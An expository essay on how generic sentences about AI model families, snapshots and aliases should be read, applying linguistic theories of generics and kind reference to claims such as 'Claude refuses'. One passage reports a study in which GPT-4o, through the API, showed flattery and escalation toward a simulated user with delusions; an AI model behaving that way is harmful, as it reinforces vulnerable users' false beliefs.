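# What claims such as "GPT-4 can" and "Claude refuses" mean when the model behind the name changes

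## Model names, versions and generic sentences

"GPT-4 can write working code" and "Claude refuses to help with that" are typical descriptions of large language models, the AI systems that generate text in reply to a user's request. OpenAI uses the name GPT-4 for some of its models, and Anthropic uses the name Claude for its own. Each name covers several versions, and the companies replace the version in service while keeping the name.

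To test the sentence "GPT-4 can write working code", someone would give GPT-4 a programming task and run the program it returns. If the program works, one version of GPT-4 has written one working program, but it is unclear from the sentence whether that is enough to make it true. Testing "Claude refuses to help with that" takes more work. The tester has to know what "that" was, send the request many times in several wordings, and count the refusals. In both cases, the tester must first decide which GPT-4 or Claude model to use, through which product and with which settings, because neither sentence specifies them.

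### From the family to a single output

A *model family* is the set of all versions that a company sells or describes under one name. Anthropic's *Models overview* calls Claude a family, and in November 2026 its current members were Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The word after "Claude" marks the tier, a class of capability and price, and the number marks the generation. Members of one family can differ widely in price and recommended use. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments), and Haiku 5.5 costs as little as $0.10. Anthropic recommends Fable for demanding reasoning and long autonomous work, and Haiku for jobs such as sorting text in bulk.

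OpenAI's names are less regular. In August 2026 *Models*, OpenAI's catalogue for developers, had twenty entries with "GPT-4" in the name, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several speech-to-text models, which aren't meant to write code. Whether all of these count as "GPT-4" depends on who is classifying them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* describes Turbo as the next generation of GPT-4, and OpenAI gives it its own entry. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, lists the Turbo and original versions under one heading in *gpt-4*. The maximum amount of text these versions can take in at once ranges from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens.

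Training produces a *checkpoint*, one fixed set of weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model turns a request into a reply. A *snapshot*, the level below the tier and the generation, is a checkpoint that the company releases under its own dated or numbered identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 or claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left out the date, so claude-opus-5-5 is the full identifier of one snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* corrects the mistaken belief among developers that such a dateless name points to whichever version is newest.

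Researchers who test a model family are testing particular snapshots of it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models to draw conclusions from rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". They refer to "GPT-4 family models", and their description of the method lists six dated snapshots, two each of the original GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. On one puzzle, in which two rules conflict and the right answer is to conclude nothing, they report that the family's scores ranged from worse than guessing to perfect. They attribute the perfect score to a GPT-4o snapshot dated 2024-05-06, but neither GPT-4o snapshot on their list has that date, so readers cannot be sure which of the two earned it.

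An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. Users and developers often type an alias without knowing it, because gpt-4o, like gpt-4o-2024-08-06, looks like the name of one fixed model.

Users interact with a *deployment*, which is the snapshot as the company serves it, with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), filters, tools, a router that directs each request, and a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic says it keeps the weights fixed for each identifier but may change the router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks the model's words. It acknowledges that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI had a more serious case. According to its *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug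 that had degraded their understanding of images, without changing the identifiers gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna. It advised developers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

Two deployments can also differ at the same moment. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user brought up conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. They held half on ChatGPT's website and half through the API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a model. On the website, GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as it did through the API. Through the API, it showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour. The researchers state openly that they relied on OpenAI's documentation to assume that the website ran the same model as chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias they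 used in the API.

The lowest level is the single output, one reply to one request. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same deployment can refuse a request and then grant it a minute later. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran a model with the randomness switched on, they allowed for this by repeating each question, up to 20 times for most models.

| Layer | An OpenAI example | An Anthropic example |
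|---|---|---|
| Family | GPT-4 | Claude |
| Tier or generation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 |
| Alias | gpt-4o | claude-sonnet-4-5 |
| Deployment | The snapshot behind a company's help desk, with that company's instructions | The snapshot inside a coding tool, with permission to run programs |
| Single output | One reply to one customer | One reply to one programmer |

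### How an alias changes its target

Each request a program sends to a model includes a model name. If the name is an alias, the provider runs the request on the snapshot the alias currently points to. When the provider later points the alias to a different snapshot, the unchanged program gets its answers from a different model.

OpenAI released gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model, on October 6, 2025. The name was an alias for the snapshot gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. OpenAI published a second snapshot, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15, on December 15, but didn't point the alias to it until January 13, 2026. A program that requested gpt-realtime-mini therefore reached the October model on January 12 and the December model on January 14.

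Developers who wanted to avoid this change could keep the older model by using its full name, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. OpenAI recommends snapshots, which fix one version of a model, to keep behaviour consistent. A snapshot works only until the company shuts it down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives July 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for the October snapshot. After that, a program that still requested it by its full name would have stopped working, whereas an alias continues to work with a substitute model.

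Aliases differ in the range of models they can point to. The alias claude-sonnet-4-5 can point only to dated releases of Sonnet 4.5. In a September 2025 edition of its *Models overview*, Anthropic said it would typically move its aliases within a week of a new release, and it advised developers to name a specific version in finished products. OpenAI routes the alias gpt-5.6 to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three tiers, and users have to request the cheaper Terra and Luna by name.

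The broadest alias is chat-latest, which stands for whichever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026, and had published four updates to it by October 7. OpenAI also changed its description of the alias, from ChatGPT's "Instant" model in May to the latest model available to paying subscribers in August. In July, OpenAI's *Chat Latest* listed no dated snapshot under the name. A tester who recorded a refusal from chat-latest in June had no dated version under that name to retest in September.

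Even where dated versions exist, it can be hard to find out when a model name switched from one to another. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer knew that gpt-4o pointed to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and wanted to know when it had started to. Without that date, nobody can say which version produced an answer saved under the name gpt-4o.

### Generic sentences

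In ordinary speech, "Claude refuses" sounds complete without such an identifier. It is a *generic sentence*, a generalisation without a word of quantity such as "all", "most" or "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives everyday examples. "Ravens are black" is true although a few ravens are white, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only adult females lay them. People also accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred carries it.

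The linguist Greg Carlson noticed in 1977 that generic sentences cannot answer "how many" questions. "Most ravens are black" tells someone how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" does not. *Prevalence*, the share of members or occasions that have the property, can range from nearly every raven to one tick in a hundred without changing the form of the sentence. Linguists still dispute what makes the low-prevalence cases acceptable. A *family-level claim* is a generic sentence whose subject is the name of a model family, so "Claude refuses" does not answer the question "How many versions of Claude refuse this?"

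Many linguists represent the missing word of quantity by a silent operator, Gen, which relates a condition to a property:

Gen *x* [*x* is a raven] [*x* is black]

In words: if something is a raven, then in general it is black. Gen can range over more than one thing at a time. Kirkpatrick and Sterken mention "birds fly" as a sentence with a doubly generic reading, because it generalises over birds and also over the occasions on which a bird might fly. "Claude refuses to help with that" can have the same structure:

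Gen *v*, *r* [*v* is a version of Claude and *r* is a request of that sort to *v*] [*v* refuses *r*]

This leaves out the share of versions that refuse and the share of requests they refuse. Someone could say "Claude refuses" because one version always refuses, or because ten versions each refuse occasionally. The formula also treats "Claude" like the plural "ravens", which is only one way to understand a name.

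A *habitual* is a sentence that ascribes a regular pattern of action to its subject. For example, "Mary smokes" can be true even while Mary is asleep. A *kind* is a category that speakers describe as a thing in its own right. "The dodo is extinct" describes a kind, since no individual dodo can be extinct.

### Exceptions and replacements

Claims about a model family can be unreliable because versions that exist at the same time can differ from each other, and because the company can replace them over time.

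Kirkpatrick and Sterken's results include a clear case of exceptions among versions. The snapshots date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are historical, but every model took the same test. The models answered yes or no, so guessing would score 50%. In one condition they answered immediately, and in another the prompt asked them to reason step by step first. The right-hand column below shows the score for immediate answers plus the change that the researchers report.

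| Snapshot | Immediate answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) | 92.7% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024-08-06) | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024-05-13) | 78.2% | 95.7% |

"GPT-4 does better than guessing on these problems" is true of all five snapshots. "GPT-4 does better when it reasons step by step" is true of only two, and the snapshot with the best immediate answers has the worst score after reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken include the snapshot dates in their table but omit them in their conclusion, where they list "GPT-4" among the models that exceeded 90%.

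Replacing models would cause trouble even if all the versions in service at one time agreed. In May 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-4* listed two snapshots, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, with the alias gpt-4 pointing to the second. OpenAI had shut down the first in March and scheduled the second, along with the alias, for shutdown on October 23. By mid-November neither was on OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having been shut down on schedule, while two snapshots of GPT-4o were due to remain until January 14, 2027. The models that people tested as "GPT-4" in 2023 are therefore probably no longer available, although part of the family was still in service. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API name twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had reversed.

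## What the name stands for in a family-level claim

People still talk about GPT-4, although the snapshots they tested under that name in 2023 are probably gone. The name must therefore stand for something else. It may stand for one continuing product, a kind whose members are the versions, a role that successive versions fill, or the single snapshot the speaker used. Each of these four readings has a test sentence that makes sense only on that reading.

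| Reading | Test sentence | Everyday parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing product | "I have subscribed to Claude since 2024." | "I have subscribed to this newspaper since 2024." |
| Kind | "GPT-4 comes in several versions." | "The potato comes in several varieties." |
| Role | "chat-latest is a different model now than it was in May." | "The president is a different person now than ten years ago." |
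| Snapshot | "Claude still has the weights it had at its release." | "The 1998 edition still has the same misprints." |

A subscriber pays for a service that continues when its models are replaced, as a newspaper continues when its staff changes. A model that comes in several versions can't be a single checkpoint. If chat-latest is now a different model, the name must refer to a position that different models occupy, since nothing can be different from itself. Of the things a name can refer to here, only a checkpoint keeps the same weights.

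"Can write working code" and "refuses to help with that" make sense on all four readings, so they don't show what the name before them stands for.

Linguists worked out most of the relevant distinctions long before GPT-4 existed, using examples about potatoes, dodos and presidents. The applications to GPT-4 and Claude below are extrapolations that these linguists did not make.

### Kinds, objects and stages

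In his 1977 dissertation, Greg Carlson divided individuals into objects, such as John or a particular dog, and kinds, such as ravens or students. Both have what he called realisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a realisation of an object is one of its stages, or temporal slices, such as John during the five minutes in which he smokes a cigarette. A realisation of a kind is an object that belongs to the kind, or a stage of one.

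Carlson used this to explain why "students are drunk" is about some students, while "students are intelligent" is about students in general. "Is drunk" describes a stage, whereas "is intelligent" describes something that lasts and so applies to the object or the kind itself. English speakers also mark this difference when they accept "John saw Bill drunk" but not "John saw Bill intelligent". Some predicates apply only to kinds, which Menéndez-Benito (2007), in lecture notes on Carlson, illustrates by contrasting "lions are widespread" with the unacceptable "John is widespread".

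Carlson's analysis of "John is smoking" is:

∃*y* [*R*(*y*, John) and *y* smokes]

The formula means that some *y* is a realisation of John, and *y* smokes. If the family Claude is a kind, "Claude is refusing my request" has the same form, and one run of one snapshot is enough to make it true. "Claude refuses requests like mine" attributes a lasting property to the snapshot or to the whole family. A user who has seen one refusal has evidence about a stage, but changing "is refusing" to "refuses" turns the report into a claim about a lasting property.

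Many machines can run a snapshot at once, so it isn't quite an object like John. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) treats the model as an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights, and distinguishes it from the hardware that runs it and from its part in a single conversation. A snapshot is therefore more like a breed than a dog, because it belongs to a larger kind and has instances of its own. Ordinary nouns can apply to both kinds and individuals, as Krifka's *Kinds of Kind Reference* illustrates with "the schnauzer is a dog" and "Fido is a dog".

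### Describing a kind and describing its members

Krifka, Carlson and other linguists argued in a joint 1995 work that "generic" covers two independent phenomena. One is reference to a kind, as in "Shockley invented the transistor", where "the transistor" means the kind of device and not a particular one. The other is the characterising sentence, which generalises over members or situations, as in "a potato contains vitamin C". Pelletier (2009), in *Generics*, locates kind reference in the noun phrase and characterisation in the sentence as a whole. Both can occur in the same sentence, as in "the potato contains vitamin C", where the subject refers to a kind and the sentence generalises over potatoes.

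English speakers usually refer to a kind with "the" or a plural, but a few kinds have proper names. Krifka's examples include *Homo sapiens* and "man", as in "Man has lived in Australia for at least 40,000 years". That sentence is about the kind, since no individual man has lived that long. Like "man" and people's names, "Claude" and "GPT-4" are singular and take no article. "Claude has written code for years" could therefore be about one model or a succession of models.

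Krifka also discusses an old Chinese paradox, "white horse is not horse". Chinese nouns need no article, so the words can mean that the kind *white horse* is not the kind *horse*, which is true even though every white horse is a horse. "GPT-4 Turbo is not GPT-4" can be true in the same way if the speaker is comparing two kinds, but it is false if the speaker means that Turbo is not one of the GPT-4 models. So OpenAI and Microsoft can both be right, though OpenAI gives Turbo a separate catalogue entry and Microsoft lists it under a shared heading.

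Kinds typically get their properties from their members, and Krifka lists several ways this happens. The right-hand column adds a possible parallel for each, but these parallels are not Krifka's.

| Type of property | Krifka's example | Parallel about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Kind predicate | "The dodo is extinct." | "GPT-4 comes in several versions." |
| Collective | "Linguists have more than 8,000 books in print." | "Claude wrote most of the company's code." |
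| Average | "The American family contains 2.3 children." | "Claude answers in four seconds." |
| Characterising | "The potato contains vitamin C." | "Claude refuses to help with that." |
| Distinguishing | "Dutchmen are good sailors." | "Claude finds serious security flaws." |
| Avant-garde | "Man set foot on the moon in 1969." | "GPT-4 passed the bar exam." |
| Representative object | "In Alaska we filmed the grizzly." | "We tested GPT-4." |

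Like the film crew, researchers who write "we tested GPT-4" met one or a few specimens and named the kind. The distinguishing type is easy to confuse with the characterising type. Pelletier points out that "Italians are good skiers" can be true because the few Italians who ski competitively are very good, while "an Italian is a good skier" is false. Similarly, someone might say "Claude finds serious security flaws" because one outstanding model does.

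### A hidden operator or a plain predicate

Linguists use the silent operator Gen to analyse characterising sentences, but most think that "the dodo is extinct" has no such operator, because it attributes a property directly to the kind. On this view, "GPT-4 comes in several versions" and "GPT-4 writes working code" look alike but have different structures. The first describes the family, while the second generalises over versions, occasions or both.

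The philosopher David Liebesman rejected this difference in 2011. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that "tigers have stripes" simply attributes having stripes to the kind, just as "dodos are extinct" attributes extinction. On this view, "GPT-4 writes working code" would simply attribute writing working code to the family.

Liebesman's view is simpler. It also fits how easily people combine both sorts of description, as in "GPT-4 comes in several versions and writes working code". The name occurs only once in that sentence, so a defender of Gen has to explain how it can refer to the family in the first half and help set up a generalisation in the second.

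The objections concern what a kind can do. Pelletier raises the puzzle that a species is abstract and so cannot be white, yet the sentence "The polar bear is white" is true. A model family is abstract too, and only a running copy of a snapshot produces a program. A defender of Liebesman can answer that a kind has such properties through its members, much as a football team scores when one of its players does. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves open how many members have to contribute.

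"Cats like themselves" poses a more technical problem, which Carlson noticed in his own early theory. If the sentence relates the kind *cat* to itself, it means "cats like cats", which is a different claim. "Claude checks its own code" has the same problem. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its models, describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes, most of which Claude also wrote. If one version reviews what another version wrote, the Claude family checks its own code, but no version has checked the code it wrote itself.

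Carlson first analysed the cats example with an operator that attaches to the predicate alone. By 1989 he had abandoned it because of sentences such as "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". The typhoon sentence can mean that typhoons in general start there, or that the area is one where typhoons start. His original operator yielded only the first meaning. Gen yields both, because it relates two conditions and can generalise over typhoons or over situations in that area.

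These objections make Gen the better-supported analysis, though they don't refute Liebesman. Gen is also more useful to a reader of claims about AI, because it leads the reader to ask which versions and which requests a claim covers. Those questions are still worth asking if the claim is a plain predication, but then they concern what makes a property belong to a family rather than the sentence's structure.

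### Roles and the models that fill them

"The president" can be about the office or its holder. "The president lives in the White House" is true of one president after another, while "the president is left-handed" is normally about whoever holds the office now.

A puzzle by the linguist Barbara Partee, which the logician Richard Montague took up in 1973, shows why a theory of meaning needs this distinction. Suppose the temperature is ninety and rising. If "the temperature" stood only for the number ninety, it would follow that ninety is rising, which is absurd. Montague instead let "the temperature" stand for a function that gives a value for each moment. "Is ninety" applies to the value now, while "is rising" depends on the values at several moments. Philosophers call such a function an individual concept.

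An alias is a function of this sort. According to OpenAI, the value of gpt-realtime-mini changed from the October snapshot to the December one in January 2026. If someone calls the model "accurate and improving," "accurate" describes the current snapshot and "improving" describes the succession of snapshots. A single snapshot doesn't improve, because its weights don't change. "Claude is good at coding and getting better" can have the same structure.

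Counting roles also differs from counting the things that fill them. Krifka notes in *Counting Configurations* that three shirts and four pairs of trousers make twelve outfits but are not enough to dress twelve people. He analyses outfits as individual concepts too. Similarly, gpt-5.6 and gpt-5.6-sol are two model names, although requests to both reach the same model.

The role reading suits aliases better than family names. An alias points to one snapshot at any moment, whereas "Claude" covers several current models. To treat "Claude" as a role, a speaker has to narrow it, for example to the model that answers on the free website. People who use only one product do this without noticing, and they may not know that a colleague's "Claude" is a different model.

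The role reading is close to the continuing-product reading, since "Claude has improved" makes sense on both. The sentence means that the same product has changed on the product reading, and that a better model has replaced a worse one on the role reading. This difference matters when someone asks whether an old test result still holds.

### When one member's feat counts for the kind

"Man set foot on the Moon in 1969" is true because Neil Armstrong did. Krifka and his co-authors called this the *avant-garde* interpretation, in which the first member of a kind to do something earns the credit for the whole kind. Pelletier adds two restrictions. The achievement has to be important for the kind, so "man ate 37 hot dogs in 12 minutes in 2005" sounds wrong, even though somebody did. The kind also has to be the right one. Armstrong was a mammal too, but "the mammal set foot on the Moon" is odd,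 and Pelletier leaves open why.

"GPT-4 passed the bar exam" fits the pattern well. Lawyers in the United States take the bar exam before they can practise, and passing it seemed an important step for AI. Whatever the quality of the evidence, the claim is true as long as one version passed once. "GPT-4 solved my crossword on Tuesday" does not credit the family in the same way, and most listeners would take it as a report about the model the speaker used. It is less clear which kind to credit for AI than for the Moon landing, since "AI passed the bar exam" sounds as natural as the sentence about GPT-4 and credits a far larger kind.

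Alternatively, a speaker may mean only that the model under test passed. On this snapshot reading, "GPT-4" is short for a longer identifier. Both readings are true in the same circumstances, but changing to the present tense causes a problem. "Man set foot on the Moon" gives nobody a reason to expect that the next person they meet could do it, whereas "GPT-4 passes the bar exam" suggests that any version would pass and would do so again.

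### Who wrote 80% of Anthropic's code?

In its June 2026 account, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. Some of the four readings fit this comparison better than others.

No single snapshot can account for the figures at both dates. Anthropic released Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview between them, so older models must have written the first few per cent. The figure for May 2026 probably also combines the work of several snapshots, since Anthropic's employees were using more than one that spring.

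The sentence cannot be read as a characterising one about versions. It would then mean that, in general, a version of Claude wrote more than 80% of the code, but two versions cannot each have written more than 80% of the same code.

The collective reading works. Pelletier's example is "the German consumer bought 11,000 BMWs last year", where the speaker adds up everyone's purchases. Anthropic's figure is also a sum:

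share in period *t* = lines merged in *t* that any version of Claude wrote ÷ all lines merged in *t*

The share has one value for early 2025 and another for May 2026, but the two values cover different models. The share could rise because the models got better, because employees used them more, or because Anthropic gave them new tools. Anthropic connects the growth in its code output in 2025 with Claude starting to run code, where before it had only suggested code for engineers to copy, and that is partly a change in deployment. The rise in the share therefore doesn't measure how much better any model became.

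The role reading also works if "Claude" stands for whatever models Anthropic's staff were using at the time. The comparison is then like saying "the president signed twice as many orders this year as three years ago" after an election has changed who is president.

Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic's wording suggests one continuing worker. It compares Claude's progress to that of employees who receive harder tasks as they gain experience, and says Claude went from "super helpful to superhuman" in under a year at one part of research, speeding up the training code for a small AI model. In May 2025 Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic's footnote correctly describes this as a comparison across models. The product improved, but a reader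 who imagines one programmer learning on the job is mistaken, because Anthropic replaced the model.

The definition of "code" matters as much as the definition of "Claude". Anthropic explains that its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. In January, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%, and that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Claude Code is a product that runs Claude models with tools, so the subject of the second claim is a deployment with its own name.

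The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) omits the date and uses the present tense, which makes a figure for one company read as a general statement about what Claude does. "Its own code" could also mean either Anthropic's code or the code that makes up Claude. The article gives the date and makes clear that the code is Anthropic's.

### Conversations and characters

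Philosophers who write about AI have proposed further candidates. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people interact with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model as the interlocutor because it is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. The interlocutor he proposes continues even if the system switches models midway through the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour a candidate that ends at such a switch. If "Claude" in "Claude refused me this morning" names Chalmers's interlocutor, it refers to something that existed only in that conversation and may have involved two snapshots. "Claude refuses" would then generalise over conversations instead of versions. But Chalmers asks what users are talking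 to, and the name may refer to something else.

Loi (2026) points out in *This Is So Claude!* that people can refer to Claude successfully without knowing what would make it the same Claude tomorrow. He discusses users who read an unfamiliar text and judge that it is "so Claude". They recognise a manner of responding that several versions may share, that a human parodist can reproduce, and that Claude can drop when asked. Loi offers no experiment and accepts that many of these judgements may depend on catchphrases, so it is uncertain whether users are recognising anything deeper. Still, this usage gives the name a meaning that the four readings leave out. Someone who complains that "the new Claude isn't very Claude" uses the name first for a version and then for a manner that the version lacks.

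## How generic claims tolerate exceptions

Even if readers know which versions "Claude" covers, they still don't know how many of them must refuse for "Claude refuses" to be true. Judging ordinary generic sentences by how many members fit them gives odd results. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although most ducks don't, since drakes and ducklings lay none. They reject "books are paperbacks", although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the share of paperbacks at over 80%.

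"Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "Ducks are female" sounds false, even though every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, but "Books are usually paperbacks" sounds true, so the silent operator Gen can't simply mean "usually".

Cohen's *Genericity* (2022) adopts Carlson's division of theories of generics into two groups. On inductivist theories, a generic is true if enough members of the kind have the property, so these theories must explain how many is enough. On rules-and-regulations theories, a generic states a rule, which can be in force however many members have the property. Carlson's example is a supermarket where bananas sell for $0.49 a pound. When the manager raises the price to $1.00, "bananas sell for $1.00 a pound" becomes true at once, before anyone has paid it. Cohen answers with a supermarket whose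 cashiers keep charging the old price by mistake. There, "bananas sell for $0.49 a pound" still has a true reading, so he concludes that some generics describe what happens and others state a rule. If a company tightens its rules but its model goes on answering as before, "the model refuses such requests" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Counting members and comparing kinds

For generics that describe what happens, Cohen is an inductivist. He treats them as judgements of probability, which can be true in an absolute or a relative way:

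Absolute: Pr(*F* | a *K* with some property in Alt(*F*)) > 0.5

Relative: Pr(*F* | a *K* with some property in Alt(*F*)) > Pr(*F* | a member of Alt(*K*) with some property in Alt(*F*))

*K* is the kind and *F* is the property. Alt(*F*) contains *F* and the properties that compete with it in the context, and Alt(*K*) contains the kinds that compete with *K*. For "ducks lay eggs", the competing properties are other ways of producing young, such as live birth. Drakes neither lay eggs nor give birth, so the calculation excludes them, and nearly all the remaining ducks lay eggs. For "ducks are female", the competing property is being male, so the calculation includes every duck, and only about half are female.

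The relative condition covers generic claims that hold for only a minority of the group. Few French people eat horsemeat, but "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" is true on Cohen's account because French people are more likely to eat it than people in general. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true for the same reason, although under 1% of mosquitoes carry it.

"Books are paperbacks" easily passes the absolute test, so Cohen excludes it by also requiring the kind to be homogeneous. The probability condition must hold in every part of the kind that people readily distinguish. His example is "primary school teachers are female", which fails if people divide teachers by sex, because the condition would then have to hold among the male teachers too. "Books are paperbacks" fails in the same way if people divide books by binding.

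Critics have found cases that neither condition handles. Humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals are, which should make "humans are autistic" true, but it sounds false. In a second, hypothetical case, fleas carry West Nile virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and multiply until they outnumber all other insects. A mosquito would then be less likely to carry the virus than an arbitrary insect, but people could still catch it from mosquitoes, and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" would still seem true. There is also experimental evidence against homogeneity. Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone found in 2010 that adults readily accept a generic when only one recognisable part of a kind has the property.

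Even so, people's ratings suggest that both of Cohen's ideas, a high share and a contrast with other kinds, matter. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, report a formula that Ryu and colleagues fitted in 2022 to ratings of 64 sentences:

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01(*P* × *C*)

*A* is acceptability, from −3 to +3, and *P* is prevalence, from 0 to 100. *C* is cue validity, or how strongly the property points to the kind, from −3 to +3. For ducks, the researchers asked how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck. When *C* is 0, the predicted rating turns positive at a prevalence of about 45%, close to Cohen's one half. When *C* is 3, it is positive at any prevalence, as with "mosquitoes carry malaria". These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. Prevalence and cue validity together explain 55% of the variance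 in people's ratings.

### Striking and characteristic properties

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie looks for those influences in the property itself. In her view, generics express the mind's default way of generalising, whereas "all" and "most" express generalisations that take more effort. Children understand by about two and a half that generics allow exceptions, and preschoolers often treat sentences with "all" or "most" as if they were generics. Leslie's view also explains why languages rarely, if ever, have a word for Gen, since the mind needs no instruction to generalise in its default way.

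Leslie also argues that Gen can't be a quantifier like "all" or "most", because the truth of sentences with those words depends only on numbers. Suppose that 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease and 1% have a damaged leg. Then "most ticks carry Lyme disease" and "most ticks have a damaged leg" are both false, and both become true if "most" is replaced with "some". But "ticks carry Lyme disease" is acceptable and "ticks have damaged legs" is not, so something other than the number must explain the difference.

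Leslie attributes part of the difference to how striking Lyme disease is. People have reason to avoid a dangerous animal even if few of its kind would harm them, so they generalise from a few cases. They also need few examples to generalise about characteristic properties, which include ways of reproducing, the functions of tools, and distinctive features such as a lion's mane.

Leslie explains why people reject "books are paperbacks" by looking at the exceptions. A drake just doesn't lay eggs, but a book that isn't a paperback has a positive property of its own, such as being a hardback. Accepting the claim would mean overlooking the hardbacks, just as accepting "ducks are female" would mean overlooking the males. This solves the puzzle neatly, although the Stanford Encyclopedia says the role of such positive exceptions needs more experimental work.

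The evidence about danger is mixed. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman found in 2010 that people accept a generic about an unfamiliar animal at a lower prevalence if the property is dangerous. But Abassy and colleagues report that Hermans and colleagues found in 2026 that this effect seems limited to intermediate prevalence. That is a problem for Leslie's account, because in her best-known examples only about one animal in a hundred has the dangerous property.

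Cohen objects that Leslie's conditions are complicated, while generics are very common in speech and feel clear and simple. Leslie replies by distinguishing what a generic means from the facts that make it true, so the meaning can be simple even if the facts are complicated. Cohen finds this distinction hard to make sense of.

If Leslie is right, "this assistant leaks passwords" can be true with far fewer cases than "this assistant answers in French" requires, so hearing both claims is not enough to conclude that the two behaviours are equally common.

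### Normal members

People accept "dogs have four legs" even though some dogs have three. The philosopher Bernhard Nickel and others explain this by taking generics to describe normal members of a kind. Nickel proposes that Gen arises in the same way as the silent "each" in "the kids sneezed" (when it means that each kid sneezed), but ranges only over normal individuals. In a related proposal by Asher, Morreau and Pelletier, the sentence about dogs is true when each dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it.

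This account works for exceptions such as albino ravens and injured dogs. It also explains why people reject "books are paperbacks", because a hardback is a normal book. Cohen makes the same point about male teachers, who are a minority but not abnormal.

"Ducks lay eggs" is harder for the normality account to explain, because a drake is a normal duck and doesn't lay eggs. Pelletier and Asher reply that the sentence is only about female ducks. But if speakers can limit the subject in this way, "ducks are female" should also be true, and so should "ducks don't lay eggs" as a claim about drakes. Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2012) also found that people are more likely to agree that an arbitrary duck lays eggs than that it is female. People who were thinking only of females should have no such preference. The account also fails to explain "ticks carry Lyme disease" and "sharks attack swimmers",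 since normal ticks and sharks don't do these things.

Cohen objects more generally that these theories do not define "normal" independently. If a white raven counts as abnormal only because ravens are black, the explanation is circular. Biologists can at least point to the mutation that makes a raven white. For a model family, "normal" could mean what the company intended, what the default settings produce, or what the most widely used version does, and a different snapshot may fit each definition.

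### A threshold that nobody knows

*The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) keeps the idea that a generic is true when prevalence is above a threshold, but doesn't fix the threshold. It models a listener who is uncertain about the threshold and has to work out what a generic implies about prevalence.

Let *x* be the prevalence and θ the threshold, both between 0 and 1. The generic is true if *x* is greater than θ. On hearing it, the listener multiplies the prior belief in each value of *x* by the probability that the threshold lies below *x*. If all thresholds are equally likely, that probability is *x* itself, because a random number between 0 and 1 has a 30% chance of falling below 0.3. The update is therefore:

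new belief in *x* ∝ *x* × prior belief in *x*

The listener doesn't rule out any prevalence above zero, but gives higher values more weight relative to the prior. A prevalence of 80% gets twice the relative weight of one of 40%.

How far the listener's expectation moves depends on the prior. With a uniform prior, all values of *x* start out equally likely and the mean is 0.50. Multiplying by *x* gives the density 2*x*, whose mean is:

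∫₀¹ *x* · 2*x* d*x* = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

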